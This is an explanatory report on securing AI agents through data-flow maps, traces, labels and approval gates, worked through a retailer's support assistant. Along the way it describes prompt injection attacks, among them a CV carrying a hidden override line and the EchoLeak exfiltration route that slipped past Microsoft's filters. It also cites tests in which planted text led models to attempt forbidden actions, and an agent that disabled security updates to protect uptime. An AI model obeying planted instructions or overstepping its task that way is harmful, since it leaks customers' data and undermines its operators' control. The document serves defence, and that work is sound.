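# Data-flow mapping, output traceability and human oversight as security controls for AI systems

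## What the three controls do and which risks they address

Data-flow mapping, output traceability and human oversight are security controls for organisations that run AI systems. Mapping means recording every source, store, process and destination of data in a system, and the flows between them. Traceability means recording each run in enough detail to work out later how a particular output or action came about. Oversight means assigning people who can approve, watch or stop what the system does. Engineers and auditors used versions of all three long before language models existed.

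The controls have become more pressing because many AI systems now read email, query databases, send messages and move money, often with nobody checking the individual steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created for such systems between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. Three incidents in 2026 tested the controls, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require records and human oversight for some systems.

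### How a deployed AI system is put together

The central component is a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. On its own, the model cannot look anything up or change anything, and it retains nothing between requests. All the information about the current task must therefore be in its context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output.

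Ordinary software around the model builds that text again for each request. The text usually begins with the system prompt, the organisation's standing instructions on the model's role, tone and rules. The user's request follows. The software may then search a collection, such as a company's help pages, for relevant passages and add them to the text (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation). It may also add memory, which consists of notes it saved from earlier sessions.

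An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The developers describe the available tools in the model's context window. The model outputs structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, so the model can use it in its next step. Each request, such as a database query, a payment or an email, is one tool call.

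Outside services accept these calls because the software presents credentials, such as a password or a secret key. The credentials normally belong to the agent or the organisation, and the person who made the request may have no such access. The software also writes logs, and the developers decide how detailed they are.

Text from many sources ends up in the model's context window. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that inserting data from tools and memory into the context window greatly expands the attack surface.

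### The risks, and why a login does not stop them

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in content that a model reads, and the model obeys it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

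The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine distinguishes commands from data, and a well-built query keeps them separate whatever the attacker types. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it processes instructions and data in the same way. Training models to favour genuine instructions and marking off outside text both make attacks harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no measure will ever prevent them completely.

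Current models differ widely in how often they obey planted text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials and the 12 cheaper models in 60%. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, come from one independent researcher, and lack confidence intervals. Still, the gap is large, and organizations are more likely to choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support.

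Data can also leak. Agent systems tend to bring together users' requests, internal documents and secret keys, which makes them an attractive target, and one injected instruction to forward this material may be enough to cause a leak. The six agencies point out that a malfunctioning tool can also leak data by accident and that this may go unnoticed.

Other harm comes from actions that the agent is permitted to take. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a "confused deputy" when someone with lower privileges manipulates it into acting for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The assistant does have access and looks the figures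 up. The manipulator may also be an outsider who never talks to the agent and only plants text for it to read.

Agents sometimes exceed their task even when nobody has manipulated them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots.

Practitioners rank these risks highly. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit community that publishes guidance on software security, highlighted hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools and abuse of privileges in its list of risks for agents. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency, the ability of a system to act beyond its intended scope, third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt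 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place. The order partly reflects practitioners' perception of the risks, which closely matches the record of known incidents for disclosure but exceeds it for prompt injection.

Rules about who may log in do little against these risks, because every login involved can be valid. The employee who wants the salaries does work there, and the assistant's key to the personnel database is genuine. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed on someone's behalf. They call authentication necessary but insufficient. Google's *Controls*, a list that matches safeguards to risks, maps user access management to only two risks, denial of service and reverse engineering of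 the model. Against data disclosure and "rogue actions", it lists safeguards including limits on an agent's permissions, logs of what the agent does, and user approval.

Restricting an agent's tools helps more, but it doesn't control how the agent uses the tools it still has. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call with particular values should go ahead. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's standard path carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

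Developers can add such a check themselves. Tight permissions are still worth having because they limit the damage from an injection, which David C measures by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. But judging an individual call requires knowing whose authority it uses and where the content that prompted it came from, and a list of permissions gives only part of that information. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox. The agent needs permission to read it, but strangers' instructions also arrive there.

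### Where the three controls come from

Data-flow maps descend from the data-flow diagrams used in software design. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) traces the company's documented method of threat modelling, a structured search for what could go wrong in a design, to an internal paper from 1999. By 2008, Microsoft's engineers were drawing diagrams of processes, data stores, data flows and outside entities such as people or other systems. They also marked trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. They chose this notation because it is easy to understand and because many attacks involve the flow of data.

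In a data-flow map, a source is a place where data enters the system, and a sink is where data leaves or takes effect, such as an outgoing email or a payment. A label is a tag on a piece of data that records how secret it is and how far to trust its origin. Software performs information-flow control when it carries these labels along with the data and blocks flows that break a stated rule. A diagram is only a model of the code, as Shostack cautioned, so it can omit links that exist. A blind spot is a flow that exists but is missing from the map, the records or the reviewer's view.

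Traceability has older roots in bookkeeping and the art trade. An audit trail lets an auditor follow a figure in the accounts back to its invoice, and a painting's provenance is the documented history that helps a buyer judge whether it is genuine. In an AI system, a trace is the linked record of the inputs, model calls, tool calls, decisions and outputs of one run, while provenance records what an output derives from and what influenced it. If a trace shows that an agent read an email and then paid a refund, provenance would show whether the amount came from the order database or the email. These records also need protection. Shostack's method treats logs as a target for deletion, and also considers repudiation, where someone denies having done something.

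Human oversight comes out of research on automation. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators, including how an operator supervises a machine that does part of the work by itself. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and a person assigned to watch an AI agent all day has the same kind of job.

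Oversight of agents often takes the form of an approval gate, where an action waits until a reviewer allows or refuses it. People can also watch a run and interrupt it, or check afterwards and reverse what went wrong. Some organisations use an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Any reviewer, human or automated, can be assessed by its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it blocks, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Testers can measure both with a seeded test, in which they plant harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions or sensitive data. The six agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

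### How the controls depend on one another

An organisation cannot record or guard a data flow it does not know about, so it needs some kind of map early on. OWASP's *General controls* lists an inventory of current AI use as part of the bare minimum for getting started. Even this inventory can be difficult to compile. Keren Katz, who co-leads OWASP's work on the agent list, said that companies already face attacks on agents, often without realising that agents are running in their environments.

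Once a team has a data-flow map, it can choose where to record activity and where to ask a person for approval. Recording typically happens at trust boundaries and sinks, and approval at the sinks where a mistake would do the most harm or be hardest to undo. Without a map, the team is likely to guard the obvious route and miss the others. For example, requiring approval for refunds achieves little if the team overlooks that the agent can also issue store vouchers.

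The reviewer in turn depends on the trace. Someone who sees only the question "send £80 to this account?" can do little but guess. If the request comes with the customer's message, the order record and the origin of the account number, the reviewer can check it against them. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why recording who acted is not enough. An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's broad access, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity, but a record of what prompted each payment might expose the attack.

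The map is then updated with what reviewers and investigators find. A refused request may reveal that a tool has more access than intended, and a trace may lead to a destination missing from the map. Shostack already wanted tools that could compare Microsoft's diagrams with its code and find important links missing from the diagrams. For agents, traces are better evidence than code of which flows occur, because the model selects its sequence of tools while it runs.

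Errors spread through the same links. A flow missing from the map will probably not be logged, so no reviewer will see it and nothing will prompt anyone to correct the map. The trace is itself a data store, usually full of customer details, so it belongs on the map too.

Logging can start before the map is finished. An agent acts on outside systems through tool calls, so recording all of them is a sensible first step, and a week of those records makes a decent first draft of the map. The draft will have gaps because, as the six agencies note, tools may take further actions outside the system's monitoring boundary.

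### A retailer's support assistant

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, includes the example of a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. Suppose another online retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads customer emails from a shared inbox, looks up orders, drafts and sends replies, and issues refunds. It also keeps a memory of short notes about each customer, which it loads when that customer writes again.

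The retailer rents the model from an outside provider and sends each context window to the provider over the internet. The system prompt sets out the assistant's tone and the main rules on returns, and a searchable collection of policy documents and help pages covers the rest. The assistant has its own credentials for the inbox, the order database and the payment service. Customers have none of these credentials and can only send emails. The surrounding software keeps a basic log. At first, the assistant sends replies and issues refunds without approval, and a small support team takes over the tickets the assistant cannot resolve.

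A ticket is one customer problem together with the messages about it. For a parcel that never arrived, the assistant's tool calls might run as follows:

1. Fetch the new email.
2. Fetch the earlier messages on the same ticket.
3. Load the memory note on the customer.
4. Look up the customer's account.
5. Look up the order.
6. Query the courier's system for the delivery status.
7. Search the policy documents for the rule on lost parcels.
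8. Search them again for the refund limit.
9. Issue the refund.
10. Save a draft reply.
11. Send the reply.
12. Update the memory note.

Other tickets need more or fewer calls, but the average is about 12. At 1,000 tickets a day, the assistant makes roughly 12,000 tool calls.

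## Mapping data flows and finding the blind spots

A data-flow map can be a drawing, a spreadsheet or a file kept with the code. The format matters less than whether the team can search the map. Most of the security value comes from later checking the map for dangerous paths and comparing it with the system's actual traffic. Both tasks require the same few facts about every flow.

### Drawing the map

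The procedure has six steps:

1. Set the scope. A workable rule is to include everything that can put text into the agent's context window and everything that receives its output, and then to follow the data one step beyond the organisation's own systems. For the support assistant, that takes in the model provider and any company to which the provider passes data.
2. List the models, agents, tools, data stores and identities. An identity is any account or key with which a person or program logs in. Teams often neglect the ones that belong to software. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), based on 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, reports that fewer than half were actively securing them. If two programs share a key, write that down, because the service they log in to cannot tell them apart.
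3. Draw each flow with its source, its sink, the type of data, the credential that opens it, and the retention period, meaning how long the sink keeps the data.
4. Mark the trust boundaries. For each flow, ask who could have written the data and who can read it at the other end. There is a boundary wherever the answer changes.
5. Name an owner. This should be someone who hears about changes before they go live, which usually means the person who runs the agent.
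6. Decide what triggers an update. A new tool, credential, supplier or type of data should do so, and so should a change to a tool's permissions or description. A change of model belongs on the list too, since a new model may use the same tools differently. A fixed date, say once a quarter, picks up the changes that nobody reported.

The retailer's map of its support assistant has 14 flows. The team counts a request and its answer as one flow, and starts a new line whenever the source, the sink or the type of data changes.

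| No. | Source | Sink | Data | Credential | Retention at the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers | Shared inbox | Emails and attachments | None needed | 2 years |
| 2 | Shared inbox | Context window | New email and earlier messages | Inbox key | One run |
| 3 | Memory store | Context window | Notes on the customer | Memory key | One run |
| 4 | Order database | Context window | Names, addresses, contact details | Order database key | One run |
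| 5 | Order database | Context window | Orders and payments | Order database key | One run |
| 6 | Courier's system | Context window | Delivery status | Courier key | One run |
| 7 | Policy collection | Context window | Return rules and help pages | Search key | One run |
| 8 | Warehouse system | Context window | Returned items received | Warehouse key | One run |
| 9 | Context window | Model provider | Everything in flows 2 to 8 | Provider key | 30 days |
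| 10 | Assistant | Payment service | Refunds | Payment key | 7 years |
| 11 | Assistant | Drafts folder | Draft replies | Inbox key | 90 days |
| 12 | Assistant | Customers | Replies | Inbox key | Outside the retailer's control |
| 13 | Assistant | Memory store | New notes | Memory key | No limit set |
| 14 | Assistant | Support team | Unresolved tickets | Helpdesk key | 2 years |

Filling in the columns raises questions before any analysis starts. Nobody has decided when memory notes should expire. The inbox key gives access to every customer's messages, although a ticket concerns only one customer. The model provider receives a copy of nearly everything, so its 30-day retention period applies to some of the retailer's most sensitive data.

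Flows 1, 6, 9, 10 and 12 cross the obvious boundary between the retailer and outsiders. Flow 3 crosses one that is easier to overlook. The assistant writes its notes from customers' emails, so text from an outsider can later come back from the retailer's own database.

### Where to get the flows from

Interviews are the quickest way to learn why a data flow exists, but they tend to miss flows that people have forgotten, never knew about or would rather not mention. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the IT company TrustedTech in which about 14% of employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them. Decision-makers, whom a mapping team would naturally interview first, were about twice as likely as other staff to use unapproved tools (65% against 31%).

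Configuration files list an agent's tools, its permissions and the addresses it may contact. They show the most the agent can do through those connections, but not what it does. They also cover only what somebody configured. In *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*, Rowe relays a warning from the security company Zscaler about AI features inside ordinary business software, which are often active by default. A team may never have made or recorded a decision about such a feature.

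Code analysis follows a value through a program to see where it can end up. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) applied this to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Its analyser, MCPInspect, searched for cases where a value supplied to a tool reaches a dangerous operation without any check. It flagged 377 tool servers in one public registry as vulnerable.

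This kind of analyser works well within a single tool but loses track of data between tools, where the model chooses the next call. The researchers also found tool descriptions that contained instructions to the model, including one to call an email-related tool after finishing its current task. A program that tracks values treats these descriptions as plain text, but they are also input to the agent, so the data-flow map should include them.

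Observed traffic is the only direct evidence of which flows occur. Tool-call records include the content but cover only calls that pass through the agent's own software. Network records cover more programs, but for encrypted traffic they usually show only the destination and volume. Neither shows where data goes after it reaches a supplier, and both miss flows that don't occur during the recording period, such as those from a job that runs once a month.

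It makes sense to start with configuration files, use interviews to explain what they contain, and save code analysis for the few tools that can do serious damage. Traffic should stay out of the declared map as far as possible, because it is mainly useful for checking that map. A team that built its first draft from tool-call records needs to check it against records from a new period, and preferably of another kind, to avoid comparing the records with themselves.

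### Searching for dangerous paths

The simplest test for a finished map is whether any one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against this combination because one prompt injection can then be enough to send the data out. He counts almost any web request as outside communication, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

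To run the test, the team marks each flow that brings in untrusted text, each flow that brings in private data and each flow that sends data somewhere an outsider can read it. The team doesn't have to trace how data moves through the model, because anything in the context window may influence any output.

On the assistant's map, untrusted text arrives through customers' emails (flow 2) and the memory notes based on them (flow 3). Private data arrives through flows 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the shared inbox also holds other customers' messages. A stranger can read only the reply (flow 12). Two untrusted inputs, four private inputs and one exposed output make 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 combinations, any of which could in principle carry one customer's data to another.

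Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously; a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does. The rule is broader than Willison's test because it also covers actions that change state without revealing any information, such as issuing a refund to the wrong person.

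The support assistant has all three properties, and Meta's example of an email assistant suggests ways to restrict them. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would defeat the purpose of a support desk. Without access to private data, the assistant couldn't check an order. A person could approve each message, but 1,000 tickets a day would require about 1,000 daily approvals. A narrower restriction is to let the assistant look up only the orders and notes of the person who wrote the email. This leaves little of anyone else's data to steal, provided the retailer can verify that the sender's address is genuine. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit while the assistant runs, because the assistant may not follow a limit set only in its system prompt.

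Memory can also carry untrusted text from one session to the next. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new start, but the assistant loads old notes into every new window. If a customer's email shapes a note on Monday, a session on Friday still contains untrusted text, even if it reads no new outside email. A team that applies the rule should therefore mark a memory note the same way as the content it came from.

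Willison likes the rule but disputes one of the combinations it treats as safe. *New prompt injection papers* (2025) points out that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's wording covers some of these cases, since a payment service is surely a sensitive system, but it doesn't cover an agent that reads strangers' comments and can post to a company's public page. Meta also says that satisfying the rule is not enough, because agents make mistakes and hold excessive privileges, and users sometimes confirm warnings blindly. The rule is therefore more useful for finding designs that need more work than for showing that a design is safe.

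The three ingredients often come from different tools, none of which looks alarming by itself. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) analysed 12,230 MCP tools and classed 5,666 of them (46%) as potentially risky. These included 472 tools that only took in outside content, 391 that only read private data and 180 that only reached the network. Someone who approves tools one at a time could approve one of each and give an agent all three ingredients without noticing. A path search therefore has to cover the whole agent and be repeated whenever the agent gains a tool.

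Paths to data theft are not the only problem worth looking for. Many analysts also go through a map with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. On the support assistant, the six might come out like this:

- Spoofing: someone forges a customer's address in an email.
- Tampering: someone alters the memory notes.
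- Repudiation: nobody can say which program issued a refund, because two of them share a key.
- Information disclosure: a reply contains another customer's address.
- Denial of service: a flood of very long emails uses up the budget for the model.
- Elevation of privilege: a customer's email leads the assistant to grant a refund that only staff may grant.

Prompt injection has no entry of its own. It might look like tampering at the inbox and elevation of privilege at the payment service. An analyst who examines the parts one by one can miss the connection, which is a good reason to do the path search first.

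MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a threat-modelling framework designed for agents. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. In mapping, it mainly helps people notice what they left off the map. The retailer's map, for instance, has nothing under evaluation and observability, even though the assistant keeps a log.

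### Subtracting declared flows from observed ones

The retailer now records a week of activity. It collects the tool-call records (about 84,000 calls), the network traffic of the servers that run the assistant, the access logs of its databases and the web traffic from the support team's computers. It then groups this data by source, sink and type of data, which gives 19 flows. Thirteen of them match the map and six were never declared. One of the 14 declared flows doesn't appear in the records.

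The six undeclared flows are:

- The assistant's software sends its log, including the full text of each context window, to an outside monitoring service.
- A nightly job copies closed tickets into the searchable policy collection, so the assistant sometimes retrieves a former customer's email as if it were a policy.
- A conversion service run by another company receives customers' attachments and turns them into plain text.
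- The program that displays draft replies automatically loads images and link previews from outside addresses.
- Two members of the support team paste foreign-language tickets into a free chatbot to translate them.
- The marketing department's AI agent reads the assistant's memory notes, which sit in a database that both departments use.

Only one of the six, the ticket archive, appears in the tool-call records. The other five bypass the assistant's tools, so the comparison needs more than one kind of record.

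Two of these flows change the result of the path search. The ticket archive adds an untrusted input and a private one, and automatic loading adds a second way out. The number of combinations rises from 8 to 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. Because these counts multiply, a map that misses a few flows can greatly understate the danger.

The owner of each undeclared flow has to either add it to the map with a stated purpose or close it. The retailer might keep the monitoring service but stop sending it full context windows. It might also remove the closed tickets from the policy collection and switch off automatic loading. Staff had a real need for the translations, so supplying an approved tool would be better than issuing a reminder.

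The missing flow is number 8, the lookup in the warehouse system. A declared flow may fail to appear because it is rare, because it is broken or because the recording cannot capture it. In this case, the order database began to include returns some months earlier, so the assistant no longer needs the warehouse system, but its key to that system still works. Revoking the key would remove an access route that nobody was watching, without affecting the assistant's work.

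Subtraction cannot reveal a flow that is missing from both lists. To estimate how many of those remain, a team needs a seeded test.

### Where flows usually hide

Unapproved AI tools, known in the industry as shadow AI, are the blind spot with the most figures. In a survey by the office technology company Ricoh, 45% of workers said they used non-approved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly (Canadian HR Reporter, *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?*, November 2026). Other estimates range from 27% of government professionals (Butler, *Shadow AI in government*, 2026) to 66% of office workers (Udinmwen, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, 2026). A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer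 training*, 2026).

The surveys use different questions, and many of the companies that pay for them sell IT or security products. Verizon's 2026 study found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not", according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). This widely repeated figure is easy to misread because the summary at the top of Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) gives it as the share of employees who use unapproved AI. A better indicator from the same study is that 67% of users reached AI services on those devices through non-corporate accounts, where the employer typically has no records and no control over data retention.

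In November 2025, the security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of 2,000 UK and US workers, which Rowe describes. About half (51%) admitted to connecting AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. This is the most worrying figure for a data-flow map, because a connection keeps working after the person has forgotten about it, while pasting a document into a chatbot leaks only that document. Bans don't seem to solve the problem, as nearly a third of the employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would carry on even if they risked disciplinary action.

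There are signs that shadow AI is causing harm. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM's 2026 study found that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the share a year earlier, and that over two-thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting it. IBM surveyed only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the 43% doesn't apply to companies in general.

Other blind spots come from the system's supporting infrastructure. Developers add logs to fix faults and seldom consider that customer data can end up in them. Ticket archives, backups and search indexes create further copies, which rarely keep the original's access rules. Copies may also lose the label showing that their text came from a stranger, as happened when the retailer's old tickets turned into policy documents.

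Two agents that look separate on paper can pass data to each other through a shared database, cache or file store without exchanging a message, and people rarely map a cache as a data route. In 2026, a package manager, the software that fetches code libraries for programmers, turned out to be such an unexpected channel at OpenAI. Where agents do send each other messages, the map should treat each message as an input with its own origin. If the support assistant summarises a customer's email for a second agent that approves compensation, the summary may carry an instruction the customer planted, which would then appear to come from a trusted agent.

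Subcontractors are hard to map because data travels further than the organisation's records show. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, and the number of such breaches was up 60% on the previous year. Security Point Break (2026) describes how attackers compromised Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, and abused its connection to the customer database Salesforce to steal access tokens. Zscaler was among the companies that lost data, although nobody had broken into its own infrastructure. A map that ended at Salesforce would have missed the connection to Drift. An organisation can fill this gap by asking each supplier which other companies receive the data and which keys they hold, and recording the answers as flows.

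IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations in its study had suffered a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), both outside the model itself.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of a missed flow concerns content that loads automatically. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

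Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta. It read emails from strangers, and it could open the files and messages available to the employee. The third part, a way to send data out, was less obvious because Copilot could not send emails by itself. However, the program that displayed its answers also loaded content they referred to, and a request for that content can carry data. A designer might well class the answers as internal because they appeared on the employee's own screen.

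Microsoft had anticipated much of this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the company had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved addresses from which the display could load content. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that could itself fetch content from elsewhere. The list controlled only the connection from the display to that service, so data could leave when the service contacted an outside address.

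A data-flow map is more useful if it records whether each approved destination passes requests on, and to whom. A destination that will contact any address on the internet counts as an outward channel, whoever runs it.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called very long for a flaw of this kind. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Part of the delay came from having to find the right teams and explain the flaw to them. Naming an owner for each data flow should shorten such delays. Microsoft finished the fix before Aim published its findings in June, and said no customers had been affected.

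EchoLeak also supports putting effort into securing the sinks. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products with similar flaws and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. This didn't require them to solve the harder problem of models following planted instructions.

### Do diagrams help people find security problems?

Two controlled experiments have tested whether data-flow diagrams help people analyse software security, with different results. In the first, *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students six questions about the security of an application made up of many small services. Each student worked once with only the source code and a written description, and once, on a similar application, with a diagram as well. They averaged 6.75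 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a statistically significant improvement of 41% (p = 0.0025).

The diagrams helped students most when listing a service's outgoing connections. Their average score on that question doubled, from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2, and it was the only question where the gain was significant by itself. This is encouraging because a mapping team's work is close to this task. The diagrams didn't save time (35 minutes with them, 34 without) or help students point to the code that proved their answers. Students who often used the diagram's links to the code did far better at pointing to that code than those who rarely did, but they chose to use the links, so they may have just been more careful.

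Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, set a different task. In a pilot study, 41 master's students read descriptions of two systems and judged which of 20 listed threats were real, when half were bogus. Some students received a data flow diagram, some could ask a language model (GPT-3.5), some had both and some had neither.

Here the diagram did not help. Students with a diagram correctly identified 6.0 of the 10 real threats on average, or 8.1 if they also had the language model. Without a diagram, the averages were 7.4 and 9.4. Mbaka and Tuma report no major difference, but their test gives p = 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the students without a diagram did better. The groups had only about ten students each, which is too few to conclude that diagrams do harm. The language model had a clearer effect, as students who used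 it recognised more real threats and also accepted more bogus ones.

A diagram may help people see how a system is connected more than it helps them judge whether a particular attack would work. This would reconcile the results, and would favour using maps to search for paths and make comparisons, and tests to establish which threats are real. The evidence is thin, because all the participants were students and neither experiment involved an AI agent. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) cites reviews which found that threat modelling is still largely manual and that few methods check its results.

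### Stale maps and unpredictable models

A data-flow map takes effort to make and may be out of date within weeks. Schneider and colleagues' results don't show whether an outdated map is still useful, because a program extracted their diagrams from the current code. An old diagram might well be worse than none if people trust it. Automating the comparison won't stop the map from going out of date, but the team will find out sooner. Once the declared flows are in a searchable file, a scheduled job can check new records against it every night and alert the owner to any new pair of source and sink.

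A map doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour, which answers the other half of the objection. Nobody can draw that behaviour in advance, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. Twelve different tool calls can come in about 479 million orders, but the assistant's map has only seven flows into the context window (2 to 8) and five through which the assistant acts (10 to 14), which makes 35 pairs of input and output. If the team assumes that any input can influence any output, those pairs cover every order of the calls. The model may use the payment key in ways nobody expects, but only if it has the key.

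The drawback of this caution is that most of the 35 pairs will never cause trouble. The map doesn't show how likely each pair is to cause it; that has to come from records of real runs.

The approach also fails when an agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or the ability to run code it has written. The sink is then "any address on the internet" or "anything this computer can reach", which is too broad to map usefully. The team first has to restrict the tool, for instance by running it on an isolated machine with a short list of permitted addresses.

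## Enforcing data-flow rules while the system runs

A data-flow map shows what the assistant can do but doesn't restrict it. To turn the map into a control, the team labels incoming data, records which labels each sink accepts, and has ordinary software compare the two before every tool call. This is called information-flow control, and its theory goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. The comparison runs in code outside the model, so an email that manipulates the model doesn't change which labels a sink accepts.

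### Labels and how they combine

A secrecy label records who may see a piece of data, and is used to keep one customer's address from reaching another customer. An integrity label records how far to trust the data's origin, which helps prevent a stranger's email from determining where a payment goes.

The support assistant can manage with a few tags. Anything from the account of a customer called Maya carries "private: Maya", anything from Tom's carries "private: Tom", and any text an outsider wrote carries "untrusted". Each tag is a restriction, so data without tags can go anywhere. When the model or a program produces something new, the output inherits the tags of all its inputs:

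label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

A summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted, even if it looks harmless. The cautious version of the rule treats everything in the context window as an input to whatever the model writes next.

Researchers write the rule in several notations. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) rates data on secrecy and trust, and gives an output the strictest secrecy level and the lowest trust level among its inputs. For two inputs, this is written (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂), where ⊔ is called a join and ⊓ a meet. *APPA* (2026) instead attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. An output keeps only the readers that all its inputs share, and removing the others has the same effect as adding restrictions.

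Each sink then needs a list of the tags it accepts, and a call goes ahead only if every tag on the data is on that list:

label(data) ⊆ accepted(sink)

Different fields of one call can have different lists. The text of a reply may draw on what the customer wrote, but the address it goes to should come from the customer's account. The retailer needs rules for the five flows through which its assistant acts:

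| Flow | Sink | What the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Payment service | Private data of the customer receiving the refund, nothing untrusted |
| 11 | Drafts folder | Everything |
| 12 | Customers | Text: untrusted data and the recipient's own private data. Address: nothing untrusted |
| 13 | Memory store | Everything, but the tags stay on the saved note |
| 14 | Support team | Everything |

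Flow 9, the copy of each context window sent to the model provider, needs separate treatment. The system sends this copy before the model proposes a tool call, so a check at the tool call comes too late to block it.

### Working through one ticket

Suppose Maya writes that her parcel hasn't arrived.

1. The context window starts with the system prompt, which has no tags.
2. The assistant fetches Maya's email, tagged "untrusted" and "private: Maya". The context window now has both tags.
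3. The assistant looks up her order, tagged "private: Maya". The union of the tags stays the same.
4. The assistant writes a reply, which inherits both tags.
5. The assistant calls the email tool, and the software checks the text and the address before anything leaves.

If the address comes from Maya's account, the reply passes. The rule for flow 12 accepts untrusted text, and the private data belongs to the recipient.

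Now suppose the sender asks for the reply to go to a second address that isn't on any account. The reply's text passes the check, but the address fails because it came from an untrusted source. Maya may have a new address, or someone may be impersonating her. The software can't determine which, so it holds the reply and refers it to the support team.

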